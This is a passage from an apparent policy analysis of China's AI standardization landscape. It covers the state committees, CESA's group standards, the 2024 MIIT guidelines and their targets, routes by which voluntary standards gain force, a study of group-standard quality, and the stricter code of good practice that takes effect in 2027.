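| TC260 | SAC's cybersecurity committee | National standards on the security of generative AI and the labelling of its output |
| TC609 | SAC's data committee | Datasets and training data |
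| MIIT/TC1 | AI committee of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industry standards |
| CCSA | China Communications Standards Association, an industry body | Early research and standards for telecoms, finance and cars |
| CESA | Industry association for electronics standards | Group standards |

SAC approved the subcommittee TC28/SC42 in March 2020, according to the *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025) from the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a research institute under MIIT. TC28/SC42 is the Chinese counterpart of the international AI standards committee, also called SC 42. By September 2024, the Chinese subcommittee had started or advanced more than 30 national standards and launched 34 industry standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows standards work in China.

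The subcommittee has also moved into specialised fields, where a scientific society might expect to have the advantage. In one week in September 2024 it set up working groups for steel, logistics, communications and construction, and CESI also lists groups for power, medicine, mining and ports. The China Electrotechnical Society (CES), which wrote four of the six known society texts, and a state committee therefore both cover AI in power grids.

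MIIT/TC1 dates only from December 2024. Within a year it had eight working groups and more than 500 member organisations, according to the World Internet Conference's *Global AI Standards Development Report* (2025). It works closely with CCSA, whose own AI committee has existed since March 2018. According to SESEC, CCSA's chairman, Wen Ku, said in July 2025 that the two committees coordinated their preliminary review of standards and divided the work clearly. CCSA's members therefore have a regular way to bring their ideas to the ministry's committee.

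TC260 has the most direct link to regulation. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other departments issued rules on labelling AI-generated content, together with a mandatory national standard on how to apply the labels. A company that ignores this standard is breaking the law, which is not true of any group standard on AI. TC260 also published six practice guides.

CESI describes China's approach as covering the "full chain" of international, national, industry and local standards. That list omits group standards, although CESI has proposed some.

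### The 2024 guide and its targets

The main plan for this work is MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which MIIT issued with SAC and two other central bodies. It sorts AI standards into seven areas, from basic terms to safety and governance, and sets three targets for 2026:

- more than 50 new national and industry standards
- more than 1,000 companies promoting and applying standards
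- Chinese participation in at least 20 international standards

The guide does not mention group standards, so a society's group standards do not count toward the first target. It mentions industry associations only as bodies that should train companies and promote the standards. A society can still contribute by sending experts to a state committee, but the resulting standard will not be in the society's name.

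The guide's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had seen no 2025 edition by October 2025. But in July 2025, MIIT/TC1 published a more detailed guide to safety and governance standards for industry and information technology that builds on the 2024 guide.

The first target looked reachable in mid-2025, when CESI listed 25 national and industry projects on large models alone. Only three of these were finished, though CESI listed another three finished standards on the security of generative AI. Nineteen of the 25 had a Z in their project number, which marks a "guiding technical document". SAC uses this form for technology that is still developing, and it is debatable whether such a document should count as a new standard.

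### CESA and its ministry institute

CESA is the societies' closest competitor because its standards have the same legal status as theirs. It also began writing AI standards early. Its *Framework and functional requirements of system for machine learning* (2019) lists functions that a system for building and running models must have, such as labelling data, tracking model versions and supporting common open-source software. Like the CES texts, it lists many functions but sets no minimum accuracy.

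CESA differs in who drafts its standards. CESI proposed the 2019 standard, took charge of it and came first on a list of 31 drafting organisations, which included Huawei, SenseTime, China Telecom and Beihang University. CESI also does much of the work on state AI standards and is a vice-chair of MIIT/TC1. Some of the people behind a CESA AI standard may well be writing the national one too.

By 2025 CESA had moved on to testing. Its *List of 13 Group Standards* (2025) includes a method for testing general language models, T/CESA 1436.1-2025, which specifies the abilities to test, the tasks and the measures. The next standard on the list does the same for models in the power industry. Two others cover models for school education and for finance and tax. A later CESA list of 28 standards has seven on AI, including ones for servers, links between AI chips, government and finance models, and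 platforms for building agents.

The electric power sector shows how many standards can cover one subject. CES has requirements for pre-trained models, CESA has a test, and SAC plans two national documents, one on technical requirements for large models in the power sector and one on how to evaluate them. A supplier to the grid could face all four. If the national documents turn out well, there would seem to be little reason to keep using the CES text.

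### How a voluntary standard gains force

A company may ignore a group standard until somebody with power over it decides otherwise. For a society's test of tumour-detection software, this could happen in several ways:

- **Contract:** A hospital writes the test into its purchase contract. A supplier whose software fails has then broken the contract.
- **Tender:** A hospital group accepts bids only from suppliers that have passed, or gives them extra points.
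- **Certification:** A laboratory runs the test and issues certificates, and buyers start asking for them.
- **Citation:** A regulator refers to the test in its rules, or a ministry makes it a condition of a subsidy.
- **Conversion:** A technical committee turns the test into a national or industry standard.

Officials want societies to pursue all of these uses. In SAC's 2024 scoring scheme for issuers, up to 30 points depend on how people use the standards. Use in testing, evaluation and certification is worth up to eight of these points; use in tenders, contracts and companies' own declarations, up to six; and adoption by government, up to five. A standard earns one point if a national policy document or national standard adopts it, but four if it sells more than 1,000 copies. Four seems far too generous, since a company can buy a copy without changing its products.

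In August 2022 a standards association in Guangzhou approved a project to write a group standard on converting group standards into national ones. The Guangzhou Institute of Standardization's drafting note (2022) gives a four-month schedule for the work. The pilot bodies had complained in 2016 that there was no well-developed route for conversion, and six years later people in Guangzhou evidently still saw a gap.

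There is little evidence so far that the societies' AI standards have gained weight by any of these routes. CES cites T/CES 128-2022, its standard on the architecture of power AI platforms, in its own draft on power AI systems. It is unclear whether any ministry, certifier or large buyer has adopted a society's AI standard.

State Grid could make the CES power standards binding on its suppliers without government help. Its companies led the drafting, and it could write the requirements into its equipment contracts. But in July 2025 CESI reported that it was already using its own tests to help large state-owned companies, including State Grid, choose base models for their systems. It had evaluated models from ten organisations, including Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu, and drawn up a "whitelist". The standards it linked to these tests were all national or industry standards.

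A place on that whitelist probably matters more to a model developer than complying with most published standards, because it can lead directly to sales. The whitelist also shows that a standard's weight depends only partly on its formal status. GB/T 45288.2-2025, the national standard on testing large models, is legally as voluntary as CIE's standard on text models, but a ministry institute with state-owned clients is promoting it.

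### What 100,000 group standards look like

The societies' standards also carry the same letter T as China's other group standards. There were more than 110,000 group standards by September 2025, according to Li (2026), in *Brief Analysis of Problems in China's Publication of Association Standards and Recommendations*. A buyer can learn from the T only that some registered body issued the document.

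*A Study on the Development Characteristics and Trends of Chinese Association Standards* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 100,000 standards that more than 8,000 bodies had posted on the national platform by the end of 2024. The study used software to split the Chinese text into words, counted the most frequent ones, and then compared bodies registered with the national Ministry of Civil Affairs to those registered locally.

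Among the nationally registered bodies' standards on "smart" technology, the term "artificial intelligence" appeared 23 times from 2018 to 2021 and 137 times from 2022 onwards, a sixfold rise in a shorter period. But smart standards of every kind were increasing, and AI's share of the count rose only from 8.1% to 9.7%. The comparison of shares is rough because the percentages printed for the later period do not all fit the same total.

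The figures do not show how much CAST's societies contributed. Nationally registered bodies include industry associations such as CESA, and these may account for much of the rise. The count could also miss standards without "artificial intelligence" in their titles, such as CIE's standard, which uses "large-model systems".

Wang and colleagues found three problems in the wider system:

- **Weak expertise:** Some issuers lack trained staff and care more about the number of standards than their quality. Wang and colleagues see this mainly in local bodies, whose output grew by 81% a year, against 67% for national ones.
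- **December surges:** Publication usually peaks in December. They suggest that some bodies hurry to finish before their annual performance reviews.
- **Splitting:** The ten most active issuers of service standards published 763 standards, of which 21 came out as 118 separate parts.

The evidence for these complaints is uneven. The dates clearly show the December peak, but the explanation for it is a guess. Counting words cannot show whether an issuer is competent, so the first complaint rests on the authors' knowledge of the field and on earlier research. The splitting figures come from services and don't directly measure splitting in AI standards.

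However, 15 of the 28 standards on CESA's list form a similar group. They cover the same five topics in smart water projects for open channels, sluice stations and pumping stations. They are numbered separately, so a count of multi-part standards would miss them. There may be good engineering reasons for the division, but it also lets CESA add 15 standards to an annual total quickly.

None of this is strong evidence against CAST's national societies, which have published few AI standards and generally have experts to call on. Their problem is the reputation of group standards, since buyers who get used to poor ones have less reason to read a good one.

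### Safety minimums and the case for speed

Wang and colleagues also object to how often "safety" appears, as it was among the five most common keywords for both national and local bodies. In their view, safety standards set minimum requirements, so they should normally be national standards, and mandatory where they protect life, property, national security or the environment. They conclude that some group standards should be national standards instead.

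This is right about minimum requirements. A carmaker that does badly on the refusal test of the China Society of Automotive Engineers (CSAE) can decline to use it, and its customers may never find out.

But a keyword count cannot distinguish minimums from the stricter voluntary requirements that group standards are supposed to contain. The argument also does not help when the state has not yet written a minimum. By the time SAC ordered work on a mandatory security standard for AI agents in 2026, CESA already had a standard for agent platforms. Without a group standard, a new product may have no standard for a year or two.

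CIE's standard on text models has a 2024 number and the comparable national standard on testing large models has a 2025 one, but CIE's lead was probably a matter of months, because the national text had already finished its trials and entered technical review by September 2024. The two standards may also cover different things. CSAE has a better claim to saving time, since its draft deals with cockpit assistants that could not have been anticipated in the 2018 national standard on voice systems.

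The state is also trying to write standards faster. The *National Standardization Development Outline* (2021) set a goal of cutting the average time to write a national standard to under 18 months by 2025, half the three years that the State Council had complained about in 2015. If SAC achieves this, the societies will have to offer something besides speed. But 18 months is still a long time in AI, and a test that a society can write in six months would be useful to developers waiting for a national standard.

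It makes sense for societies to write the first standards where none exist, and for the state to take over the minimum safety requirements once people know what those should be. For AI, this depends on successfully converting the societies' standards into national ones, because otherwise the national committee starts again and loses what the society learned.

### The government's attempts to improve quality

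Officials had noticed the quality problem well before 2025. SAC's *Opinions on Promoting the High-quality Development of Association Standards* (2022) criticized group standards (also translated as "association standards") for poor targeting, mediocre performance and unregulated use. Seventeen departments issued the policy jointly, as the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation (2022) noted when it asked local societies for good examples.

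The departments wanted issuers to employ dedicated staff, evaluate themselves and join a public list of bodies that follow good practice. They promised a mechanism for using group standards in recommended national standards. They also told issuers to consult the Cyberspace Administration and the relevant ministries on cybersecurity standards that affect national security or the public interest. This instruction could cover a good deal of AI, and following it would reduce the speed and independence that are a society's main advantages.

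Some of the incentives may have made matters worse. The 2022 policy encourages local governments to reward successful group standards. It also encourages universities and companies to give these standards more weight when awarding professional titles. An engineer who needs a standard for promotion has a reason to write one even if nobody will use it. The policy does ask for results, but they are much harder to measure than the number of standards.

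SAC also began trials that year to evaluate issuers' capability. Shanghai's market regulator (2022) first looked for issuers that had not registered on the national or city platform, and planned to adapt SAC's indicators and grade issuers by level. SAC's 2024 scoring scheme went further by setting basic conditions. An issuer must have at least three full-time standards staff of its own, and no more than 30% of a standard's technical requirements may match those in existing standards.

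### A stricter code from 2027

The latest step is GB/T 20004, a national code of good practice that replaces guides from 2016 and 2018. SESEC's *Call for Comment* (2026) dates the draft 28 May 2026 and gives 2 August as the deadline for comments. Completion was planned within the year, according to the draft's explanatory note, SAC/TC 286's *Code of Good Practice for Association Standardization* (2026). The finished code takes effect on 1 January 2027, and some details may differ from the May draft.

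Zhu, Song and colleagues' draft, *Association Standardization — Code for Good Practice* (2026), turns the staffing rule and the 30% limit into requirements of the national code. An issuer that breaks either one is "unqualified", whatever its score on everything else. An issuer is also unqualified if it charges companies to take part in drafting or to have their names on a standard. Issuers may not write a standard for a single company or pay an outside firm to write one.

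Under other clauses, at least seven experts should review each standard, and the drafters and their colleagues may not be reviewers. Issuers should check necessary technical figures by experiment. They should also generally review each standard within three years, compared with five for state standards.

Several of these rules would have improved the societies' AI drafts. Requirements must be possible to carry out and verify, which is a problem for the loosely defined performance tests in CES's draft on power AI systems. A trial run would have exposed the mistake in CSAE's refusal formula. Group standards may not contain brand names, so CES would have to remove Huawei's Ascend chips from its examples. They also may not include general requirements to comply with laws, so CES would have to remove its sentence on the Data Security Law.

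On safety, the draft leans towards the position of Wang and colleagues. It lists safety among the basic subjects on which issuers should follow national standards and generally not make their own rules. A strict reading would leave societies little room to write general safety requirements for AI, though a test for one product might still be acceptable. CSAE is one of the organisations that drafted the code, so it has had a chance to influence the wording.

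The 30% limit will be awkward to apply to AI. Two good tests of a language model may both include summarising, answering questions and writing code, and a large overlap would make their results easier to compare. A society could stay under the limit by choosing odd tasks, but that would make its test worse. Citing the existing standard is better, since cited material does not count towards the limit.

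The new code is a recommended national standard, as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) states, so it is legally voluntary, like the group standards it is meant to improve. SESEC nevertheless describes it as more binding than the old guides. The code's force will depend on whether regulators use its grades, for example to choose which standards to convert or which issuers to support.

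Small societies may find the staffing rule the hardest to meet. A society with only the five dedicated staff that CAST normally requires would have to assign three of them to standards full time, and it could not use a CAST project grant to pay them.
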